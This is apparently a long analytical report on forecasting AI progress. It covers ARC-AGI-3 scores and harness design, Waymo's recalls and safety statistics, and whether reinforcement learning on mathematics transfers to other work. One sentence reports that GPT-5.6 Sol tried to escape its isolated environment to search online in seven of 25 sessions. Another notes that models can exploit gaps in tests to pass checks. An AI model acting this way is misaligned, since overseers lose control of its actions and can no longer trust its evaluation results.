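The Foundation also favored a plain harness on principle. People solved the games on first sight without special tools, and it thought a generally intelligent machine should be able to do the same. Early trials had shown that results from a tailored harness can be misleading. Researchers at Duke University built one with three of the public games in mind, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

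OpenAI argued that much of the confusion came from the harness. Its models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, which they can also access when customers use them. The standard harness deleted that reasoning, which was itself a distribution shift from training. The comparison with people was also uneven, because the human testers could remember their earlier thinking.

Chollet largely accepted the point about memory. In a reply that appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

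Each side was partly right about GPT-5.6 Sol. The settings nearly tripled its score, so the official result did not reflect most of what it could do on the public games. But even with its memory restored, it scored 38.3% on games where the average tester scored about 48%. The standard harness also told the model that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn, so it could have written down what it needed. A person who expected to forget their reasoning would take careful notes, but GPT-5.6 Sol's were brief. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 81.2% under the same restrictions, so a model that took good notes could pass the test.

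Other harnesses produced even larger gains on the public games. The developer Jeremy Berman gave Claude Opus 5 an ordinary coding environment, a command for making moves and a log of the game, with no advice about ARC-AGI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's article *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026) reports that the model scored 96.2%, compared with its official 30.2% on the private games. Opus 5 wrote 269 small programs, including nine working game simulators, at a total cost of $540. With the same set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7%, and in seven of its 25 sessions it tried to escape its isolated environment to look for answers online.

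*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a more elaborate harness. It had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened in the game, and use it to plan moves. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99%, with a second model retrying the games it did badly on.

These results have to be discounted somewhat, because the public games are easier than the private ones and anyone who designs a harness can study the public games first. Zeng and colleagues also kept the better of two scores for each game they reran. Berman's result is the more informative of the two because the harness contained no guidance about the games. It suggests that by July 2026 a leading model could learn most of these games if it had a place to keep notes and run code.

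Anyone forecasting what AI systems will do in practice should therefore usually test them with the memory and tools that their users will give them.

### How Astra solved the games

In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra had to choose which notes to carry forward, so ARC Prize could read them. Astra had invented a compact notation for each game. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" as a plan for moving the coloured mechanisms in order. In other notes, it recorded where each control was, which way the player was facing, or what the player was carrying. In effect, Astra was writing down a small model of the game and planning with it, a step that ARC Prize had found missing in May.

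At maximum effort with the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it needed about half as many. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that solved a game would need far more exploration than a person. But leading models tended either to misunderstand a game completely or to grasp the rules and then play about as efficiently as a person.

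ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness where it could execute code. For tu93, a maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs for fighting guards and avoiding patrols as it met them, and another to check its predictions against the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so their results can't be fairly compared with this run.

### Adapting to the new, or practising the style

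The rise from 0.5% to 99.9% in less than six months may mean that models became able to learn unfamiliar games in general, or that developers trained them on so many similar games that the test games were no longer unfamiliar.

The Foundation thinks something like the second happened with the earlier versions. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes how a developer could do it. A model invents new puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. The private puzzles would stay secret, but the model would have practised on puzzles very similar to nearly all of them. The report also cites evidence from the Foundation's test of Google's Gemini 3. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses. The model had evidently seen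 many such puzzles, although that doesn't prove Google trained it on them deliberately.

For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation designed the private games to differ from the public ones, so models cannot rely on memorised solutions and benefit less from narrow practice. Developers could still train models on a broad range of grid games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, and so could have trained for it.

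The same article reports the most direct test of the two readings. Guanghan Ning keeps a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness. Claude Opus 5 had far outscored earlier models on ARC-AGI-3, but on Witness it only tied with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and its lead over Claude Opus 4.8 was much smaller. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, apparently because it recognised the type of game. In a game that combined rules in a less usual way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning said this pattern was consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result could be a fluke, that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, and that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall. Ning agreed that there had been some broader improvement.

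In ARC Prize's results, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on the games of ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8% in October. These gaps are some evidence that success on the puzzles doesn't reflect a general ability to handle new tasks. However, the games are harder, and the harness may have held these models back as it did GPT-5.6 Sol.

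Some systems clearly learn during the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with an openly available model. Its agents tried short sequences of moves, then saved confirmed rules, reusable code and rejected guesses in files. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so it had to learn each game's rules while playing. But one of the selected entries used weights from reinforcement learning, and that training may have improved how it explored.

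The two readings are therefore compatible. Training on enough games can teach a general method for learning games, much as agents in the Procgen experiments learned rules that worked on new levels after training on thousands of others. The implications for forecasts depend on how far such a method extends beyond small games on a grid.

Developers could measure this by training a model twice, once with puzzles and games of this type and once without, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did when they removed sketches from CLIP's training pictures. If the copy trained without them still learned the games, practice in the style could not be the explanation. The results pages that companies and ARC Prize publish include no such experiment, and outsiders cannot run one because they lack the training data.

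An easier test is to give a finished model a new kind of task that appeared after its training ended. The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether AI can come up with new ideas, in early 2027. High scores from models that already exist would favour the first reading. Low scores would be harder to interpret, because the Foundation designs each version to expose what current AI cannot do. Early scores would be low partly because of how it chose the tasks, as they were for the photographs in ImageNet-A. A fairer test would use tasks chosen without checking how models did on them, and would have people attempt the same tasks for comparison. It should report results for each task, since a model can have a high average and still fail on unusual games where a trained habit doesn't work.

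On either reading, a low score at launch was a poor guide to how long the gap would last. AI took about five years to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1, at most 15 months on ARC-AGI-2, and just over five months on ARC-AGI-3 if results with the provider's harness count. Like CLIP's results, this weakens the premise that the gap will last, but mainly for tasks like these. The *ARC-AGI-3* report holds that reasoning models can master a field when they have enough knowledge of it and exact feedback on their answers. A game provides that feedback when it registers a win. ARC Prize adds that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The speed of progress on them is therefore weaker evidence about tasks whose results can't be verified.

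## Driverless cars, rare situations and missed dates

Unlike in an ARC-AGI game, mistakes in driving can hurt people and the rules can change. Driverless cars are the clearest case of brittleness delaying a technology. Companies promised them for dates between 2017 and 2021. In late 2026, they carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American urban areas and have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But in November, California barred Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, from the state's freeways because Waymo's cars kept entering roadworks.

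### What companies predicted

| Date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Selected Phoenix residents rode with a safety driver in 2017. Driverless rides opened to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
| August 2013 | Nissan: several self-driving models ready for sale by 2020 | Nissan's 2020 models still needed an attentive driver |
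| August 2016 | Ford: cars without steering wheels, in high volume, for ride services by 2021 | Ford produced none, and its self-driving partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
| November 2017 | General Motors: driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 | Its Cruise division began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 and stopped in 2023. GM ended the project in 2024 |
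| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla: over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

Brin's prediction came closest. It was right if the selected riders of 2017 count as ordinary people; otherwise it was off by three years. Musk's was the furthest off. Six years after the date Musk gave, Waymo had to recall its whole fleet, which Rivers (2026) puts at 4,488 vehicles in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

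These missed predictions are not a fair sample of expert opinion, because they are famous and the executives who made them were competing for investors and engineers. Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, told a conference in March 2016 that the wait might be three years in some places and thirty in others. He expected the cars to come first to places with good weather and easy roads, which is roughly what happened.

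The delay had other causes besides brittleness. Sensors were expensive, and Ford and GM gave up partly because they did not expect to make a profit soon. But profit was far off largely because the cars still needed a person ready to take over.

### Individually rare, jointly frequent

Most driving is routine, and prototypes handled it well by the early 2010s. The rest consists of rare situations. In October 2023, for example, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began its usual manoeuvre of pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but almost any human driver would have known not to do it with a person under the car. Few engineers would have thought to test that case.

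Let $r_i$ be how often a situation of kind $i$ comes up per mile, and $q_i$ the chance that the car handles it fatally. The rate of deaths per mile from unusual situations is then

$$\sum_i r_i\,q_i$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation and that each occurs once in 10 million miles. Although each kind is rare, a car would meet one of them every 1,000 miles on average. Americans suffer about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Even if a driverless car were perfectly safe in routine driving, it could match that rate only if no more than about one unusual situation in 92,000 led to a death.

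Driving on the road uncovers these situations slowly. Google's cars drove themselves about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. With the invented numbers, they would have met only 12% of the 10,000 kinds of situation. In reality, some situations are much rarer than others, so new ones keep turning up however far the cars drive, though less and less often. People cope with new situations by using knowledge from outside driving. Someone who has never seen a mattress fall off a lorry still knows that it is soft, that it may slide and that the driver behind is about to brake.

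### How many miles would show that a car is safe

The same rarity makes safety hard to measure. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Let $R$ be the chance of getting through a mile without a death. The chance of $n$ such miles in a row is $R^n$, so a test of $n$ miles without a death supports the claim with confidence

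$$C = 1 - R^n, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- **Benchmark:** 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American rate in 2013, so $R = 1 - 1.09\times10^{-8}$.
- **Confidence:** 95%, so $C = 0.95$.
- **Result:** nobody dies during the test.
- **Constant risk:** every mile is equally dangerous, and the software stays the same throughout.

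Then

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers would take much longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the equivalent test for injuries would take 161 million miles.

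Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. A year later, Kalra told Congress in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* (2017) that the software improves mainly through varied experience on real roads, but that gaining this experience puts other people at risk. Kalra recommended starting with limited uses in constrained environments.

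Waymo took that route and reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to the RAND figure of 275 million, but it is not conclusive, because two of the assumptions behind that figure fail. First, the figure assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The Waymo was not to blame, but the benchmark counts every death regardless of fault. With one death, Kalra and Paddock's method requires about 435 million miles. Second, the figure assumes the software stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing it, so the miles driven by one version are only indirect evidence about the next.

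### School buses, closed lanes and dead traffic lights

Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because, after a software update, some of its cars stopped for school buses but drove on too early. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), the software had long included a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses. The update, released in August 2025, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way and prioritized moving aside over staying put.

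The first known case came on 22 September, and Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The repair seems to have been incomplete. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the update had worked, and Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review came after it. Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

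The failure looks like brittleness, because a competent driver who has stopped for a school bus has no difficulty staying stopped. It is not a pure case of distribution shift, though, because the software changed rather than the buses. Human drivers also sometimes fail to stop for school buses, and Waymo looked at how often this happens before deciding on the recall.

Roadworks caused more lasting trouble. Waymo halted freeway rides in May 2026 after several cars drove into closed sections. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*), and in late July it began to return to the freeways. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, until an officer swerved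 in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all state freeways on 11 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department's finding that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into construction zones with workers present. Waymo pointed out that the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, but it also suspended freeway rides in every other state. It then recalled its entire fleet twice, once because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and once because they had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

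The power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed a different weakness, in the remote support that driverless cars rely on. Traffic lights went out across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked the road. Waymo said that its software treats a dead light as a four-way stop, as the law requires, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But the software sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and the power cut produced so many requests at once that the workers fell behind and the cars waited. A remote team large enough to handle unusual situations that arise independently, a few at a time, can be too small when one event confuses hundreds of cars in the same hour.

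In these cases, a stop arm, a row of cones, an officer's hand or a dead signal temporarily overrode the ordinary rules of the road. People deal with these easily because they understand why the arm or the cones are there. The roadworks problem recurred after a recall, which suggests that Waymo had corrected particular versions of it without giving the software a general understanding of closures. Similarly, KataGo's developers trained it against one kind of ring, and it then lost to another.

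### The record in late 2026

Despite these failures, Waymo's service is large and growing. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found from the state regulator's data that Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Nationally, it operates in 13 or 15 urban areas, depending on the count. In the third quarter its cars drove 33.3 million miles in California and had 201 collisions, counting even the slightest contact. That rate, 6.0 per million miles, is the lowest in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable figures.

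The main source for comparisons with human drivers is Waymo itself. It reports that over 270 million miles its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing a serious injury or death. Waymo says the 82% reduction amounts to 841 crashes, which implies about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance. That gap is far too wide to be chance. An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo staff covered 56 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, its results included 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians.

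Empty cars may bias the injury comparison. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt, but 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California last quarter were driven without a rider. This would lower its injury count even if it crashed just as often and as hard. However, Waymo (2026) also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, over 220 million miles to March. That measure depends much less on who is inside, so empty cars can't explain most of the difference.

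A more serious limit is that Waymo's human benchmark is for surface streets, so its figures do not show how its cars compare with people on freeways, where the November incidents happened. According to Quartz (2026), the cars also travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. There is strong evidence that they injure fewer people than human drivers do on those roads, but the evidence on deaths, though encouraging, is still thin, and there is no comparable evidence about unmapped country roads.

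So a system can be safer than people on average and still fail at things people find easy. Most human crashes come from speeding, drinking, tiredness and inattention. A computer has none of these faults, so it can make some mistakes that no alert human would make and still have a better safety record.

### What closed the gap

Part of the gap closed because companies made the task smaller. With a detailed map, the software does not have to work out every lane and signal from scratch, though the map no longer matches the road when a lane is closed. Waymo also chooses where its cars go. Even before the ban, it offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It enters a new city in stages, beginning with closed-course trials and then phased tests on public roads.

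Remote workers help with some of the situations the cars can't handle alone. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter, or 4.9 per thousand miles. At that rate, a person who drove 10,000 miles a year would call for help 49 times. The workers do not steer, and many requests may be as minor as confirming that a dead signal is safe to cross, so these stops should not be read as near-disasters. But the rate was the same as in the previous quarter, so the cars were not becoming noticeably more independent.

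The ability to stop and ask for help can also make a failure less serious. On a city street, a car that can't interpret a situation can usually wait, which delays the drivers behind it but avoids a potential crash. This doesn't help when the software is confidently wrong, as it was beside the school buses. Stopping is much more dangerous in fast traffic, which is probably one reason driverless cars were late to reach freeways.

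The software also improved. Waymo makes heavy use of simulation, which Kalra and Paddock had recommended as a supplement to road tests, because engineers can stage a rare event thousands of times without waiting for it to happen. It has also adopted newer and larger neural networks. Public crash data can't show how much each of these contributed, because the software, the fleet and the service area all changed at the same time.

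The speed of expansion is the best evidence of general competence. Waymo opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on the same day in September 2026 (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). The next month it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). No two cities have the same junctions or driving habits, so a system that had only memorised Phoenix could not have spread this way. Millions of rides also include many small combinations of events that never occurred in training.

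That competence still depends on the maps and the remote workers. A company could measure how much by testing the same software on closed courses with and without a map, or by counting how often it would have acted wrongly had nobody answered its requests. On the available evidence, Waymo's cars have a transferable skill at city driving but are weak where temporary instructions replace the usual rules. The company made the skill useful by keeping the cars out of the hardest places and paying people to help with some of the other difficult situations. That took much longer than the executives expected in 2016, but it did not require software that could handle everything a human driver can.

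### When one mistake is enough

Driverless cars make their mistakes in public, and a collision can't be undone. California closed its freeways to Waymo over incidents in which nobody was hurt, and mishandling one kind of situation was enough to stop freeway rides in all five areas. When failures are serious, visible and impossible to retry, a system that is right 99% of the time may be useless, and brittleness can delay a technology for years.

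Software agents are in the same position when their actions take effect at once and nobody can reverse them, such as sending a payment, deleting the only copy of a database or changing the controls of a power station. For such work, the history of driverless cars is a reasonable guide, and it suggests a slow start with restricted tasks and people on call. It is a poor guide to work in which an agent can fail without affecting anyone, check the result and try again, such as writing a program or searching for a proof. A single job may include both kinds of work. An agent can safely discard a hundred faulty drafts of a program, but if it installs the final version on a hospital's live system, a mistake may reach patients before anyone can correct it.

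## Whether training on mathematics and code carries over to other work

Work that an agent can check and retry is also easy to train on, and since late 2024 much of the progress in language models has come from reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. Most work has no definite answer to check against, so forecasts depend on how much this training improves performance on other tasks. In experiments on small models, part of the gain carries over, mostly to other tasks with definite answers. The leading models of late 2026 are still worse than experts at work that calls for judgement, but they are improving, and developers can also train them directly on some of that work.

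### Why quick checks make training easy

To train a model on a mathematics problem, software has the model write a group of solutions and compares each final answer with the known one. Solution $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common training method, GRPO, then calculates

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation. Training makes a solution's steps more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. When two of eight solutions are right, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. When all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

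Developers therefore need problems that the model sometimes solves and a way to check many answers quickly. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which one training run scored about 61,000 answers in roughly three hours. A company training a model on business strategy in the same way would need to know the results of about 61,000 strategies.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the fields where software can check answers: mathematics, code with tests, formal logic, facts in a database, and games with a win or loss. Checking answers with a fixed rule avoids the errors of judgement made by a model trained to judge them. But the model being trained can still find wrong answers that pass the check, for instance by exploiting gaps in a program's tests.

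Tasks outside these fields are hard to check for different reasons, and *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks*, a post on LessWrong, argues against treating them as a single category. A drug trial gives a clear result, but it is slow and expensive. Luck can also hide the effect of a decision. If luck moves a company's profits ten times as much as a better strategy does, telling the better strategy from the worse one takes roughly a hundred trials. In philosophy, experts may never agree on the answer. A reader commenting on the post predicts that AI will automate tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than the others.

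When answers can't be checked quickly, developers usually collect people's preferences between answers and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model's score then replaces the check. This works for almost any request, but the model being trained may learn to write whatever the reward model overrates. Reward models could also cover harder material, such as questions with no agreed answer. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that simple extra training brings out a model's ability to evaluate arguments about such questions, and suggests building reward models this way.

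### Experiments with small models

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most models that did well in mathematics did not carry their gains over to other subjects. Those tuned with reinforcement learning carried over more of their gains than those trained to imitate worked solutions. But the models also differed in size and training data, so the researchers set up a controlled comparison.

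The researchers trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. For the imitation copy, a larger model wrote solutions, and the researchers trained the copy to reproduce the ones with correct answers. The reinforcement learning copy wrote its own solutions and earned a reward when the final answer was right. The table shows average scores, in percent, on three groups of four tests.

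| Tests | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, medicine, code and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, common sense, following instructions and spotting false statements | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, apparently by mistake, since the four scores average 51.0.)

Imitation raised the mathematics score almost as much as reinforcement learning did, but it more than halved the average on the last group. The score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3% with imitation but rose slightly, to 70.0%, with reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that imitation pushes a model towards another model's way of writing, while reinforcement learning strengthens solutions the model could already produce. Huan and colleagues compared each copy's next-word probabilities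 with the original model's and found that reinforcement learning had changed them much less than imitation had. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning mainly affected words that connect steps of an argument, such as "But" and "So", while imitation also shifted many words unrelated to the task.

Reinforcement learning added 83 points in total across science, medicine, code and planning, but 55 of them came from the planning test, so the averages make the benefit look more even than it was. The original model had scored 10.7% on the planning test, and imitation raised that score more than reinforcement learning did, so much of the gain may have come from learning to answer in the expected form. The medical score rose by less than 3 points. Code gives better evidence of transfer, because reinforcement learning raised that score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while imitation lowered it to 21.9%.

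Yin and colleagues tested whether the gains extend to requests with no single right answer. They trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each, and varied the prompts and the source of the reward separately. They had another language model compare the open-ended answers with those from a version of GPT-4. The last two columns show the percentage of comparisons the trained model won on two collections of requests.

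| Training prompts and reward | Mathematics | Code | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics raised the code score by 24 points, although the problems included almost no programming. Training on chat requests, without an answer key, raised it just as much. This suggests that the original model probably had much of the ability already, and that almost any reinforcement learning would have brought it out. Most of the gain in mathematics and code also came within the first 1,000 prompts.

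The training improved reasoning as well as presentation. The share of mathematics answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to about 20%, and formatting errors had been rare from the start. The trained models also stayed ahead of the original on competition problems when each model had 32 attempts. If training had only made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, the original should have caught up with that many attempts.

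Training on mathematics problems with checked answers gave 45% of the improvement that chat training gave on open-ended requests in AlpacaEval, and 71% in Arena-Hard. That is a lot of transfer from a subject so unlike conversation, although some of it may again come from a raw model learning to answer at all. Training on more checked problems did not close the gap. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many problems, from many subjects, won only 30.3% of the AlpacaEval comparisons. The comparisons favour models trained to please a judge, but the gap on Arena-Hard remained after Yin and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting.

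Two other studies from 2026 limit how far we can generalise. *Transferability for General Reasoning* found that the benefit to other subjects varies sharply with the subject used for training. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, the researchers trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose from 13% to 55% after imitation and to 65% after reinforcement learning. Part of the first gain came from formatting, because the original model had often lost marks for not putting its answers in the required format. The researchers attribute the transfer to reinforcement learning. If they are right, the transfer was about ten points, and it was from one kind of mathematics to another.

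The models in the two controlled experiments have 4 and 14 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models, and each was trained on a few thousand prompts or on a single subject. Leading companies combine many kinds of training and do not publish versions of their models with one kind left out, so the amount of transfer in the leading models is unknown.

### METR's tests of judgement

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has measured how well leading models do on work that requires judgement. Its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that matter for automating AI research. Alongside its tests of time horizon, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which its researchers scored. Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring, and no program can check that. Newsroom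 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The designs have improved, however. A year earlier, METR rated the models' work "clearly below the bar". Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", though METR evidently still would not want to use their designs.

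Two coarse ratings a year apart show the direction of change but not its speed. Rating work only as useful or useless can also hide steady progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models from a three-year period on one task, reproducing a piece of research. A pass-or-fail score made the ability seem to appear suddenly, while a finer score showed a trend visible for years. One task can't establish how common this is, but METR's evaluation designs could be following the same pattern. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will stay hard to establish.

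METR found a similar contrast within single models in earlier reviews. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On an open-ended research task, however, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. In September, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. OpenAI has found that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's older, more verifiable tasks.

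Sceptics expected models to fall short on open-ended tasks, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that it was no surprise when they did. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog likewise describes models as typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or mathematics. Sceptics argue that skill stays near what developers trained, because checking answers rewards only correctness, and not taste, tact or a sense of which question matters. The experiment by Yin and colleagues partly supports this explanation. The first few thousand checked problems improved open-ended answers considerably, but adding more did not help.

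### Whether judgement is improving more slowly

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that being worse at something is different from not improving quickly. If a model's present skill at a task is $J$, human skill is $H$, and the model gains $g$ a year, then it reaches the human level after

$$\frac{H-J}{g}$$

years. The model's skill at mathematics does not come into it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 100 in mathematics and gains 20 a year, and scores 50 in judgement and gains 15 a year, while people score 80 in judgement. After two years, the model's judgement matches that of people, although it has fallen further behind the model's own mathematics.

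Todd thinks that AI is only a couple of years behind on harder-to-verify tasks, and lists every example of their progress that Todd could find. The most relevant is a benchmark of conceptual reasoning called LMCA, from the non-profit Redwood Research. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as 560 texts that take a position, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings by experts. The model rates the same arguments, and its score is the correlation between its ratings $m_i$ and the experts' ratings $e_i$:

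$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(e_i-\bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i-\bar e)^2}}$$

A model that ranks arguments in the same order as the experts gets a high score even if all its ratings are too high. According to Todd, scores have risen steadily for three years and will reach the level of human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues.

METR's finding on philosophical arguments does not contradict this forecast, because models can be below the experts in 2026 and catch up by 2028. The finding probably comes from the same benchmark, since METR (2026) used LMCA to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September. However, the forecast assumes that a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, will keep rising at the same rate even as it nears the experts' level. That level is uncertain, because more than half of the arguments have only one expert rating and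 so can't be used to measure how well experts agree. Rating somebody else's argument may also be easier than coming up with a good one. Todd mentions similar results from another Redwood test, in which models commented on research notes and people graded the comments.

Models may have seen some of this material in training. The full dataset is not public, but researchers can request it, and *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* offered to share about 500 of the more than 1,000 arguments rated by then. There is no evidence that a leading company trained on them. People also discuss decision theory and AI safety at length online, so models may know the usual objections to many of the positions. LMCA is therefore a better test of judgement on familiar topics than on new ones.

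Todd's evidence on research taste comes from a benchmark in which a model designs experiments to improve some result, such as how well another model performs after extra training. A model with better taste gets the same result with less computation. Scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026. But software can measure both the result and the computation, so the task is verifiable and developers could train on it in the usual way. The benchmark also supplies the goal, so it doesn't test the choice of an interesting problem, which is part of Todd's own definition of research taste and closer to what METR's evaluation-design task requires.

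For legal work, Todd cites a benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. GPT-5.4 completed none of the benchmark's tasks in March 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. The two scores come from separate leaderboards, one labelled version 1, so the tasks or the scoring may have changed. Companies also have a commercial reason to train models on legal tasks. If they did, the rise shows that such training works but not that skill in mathematics carried over to law.

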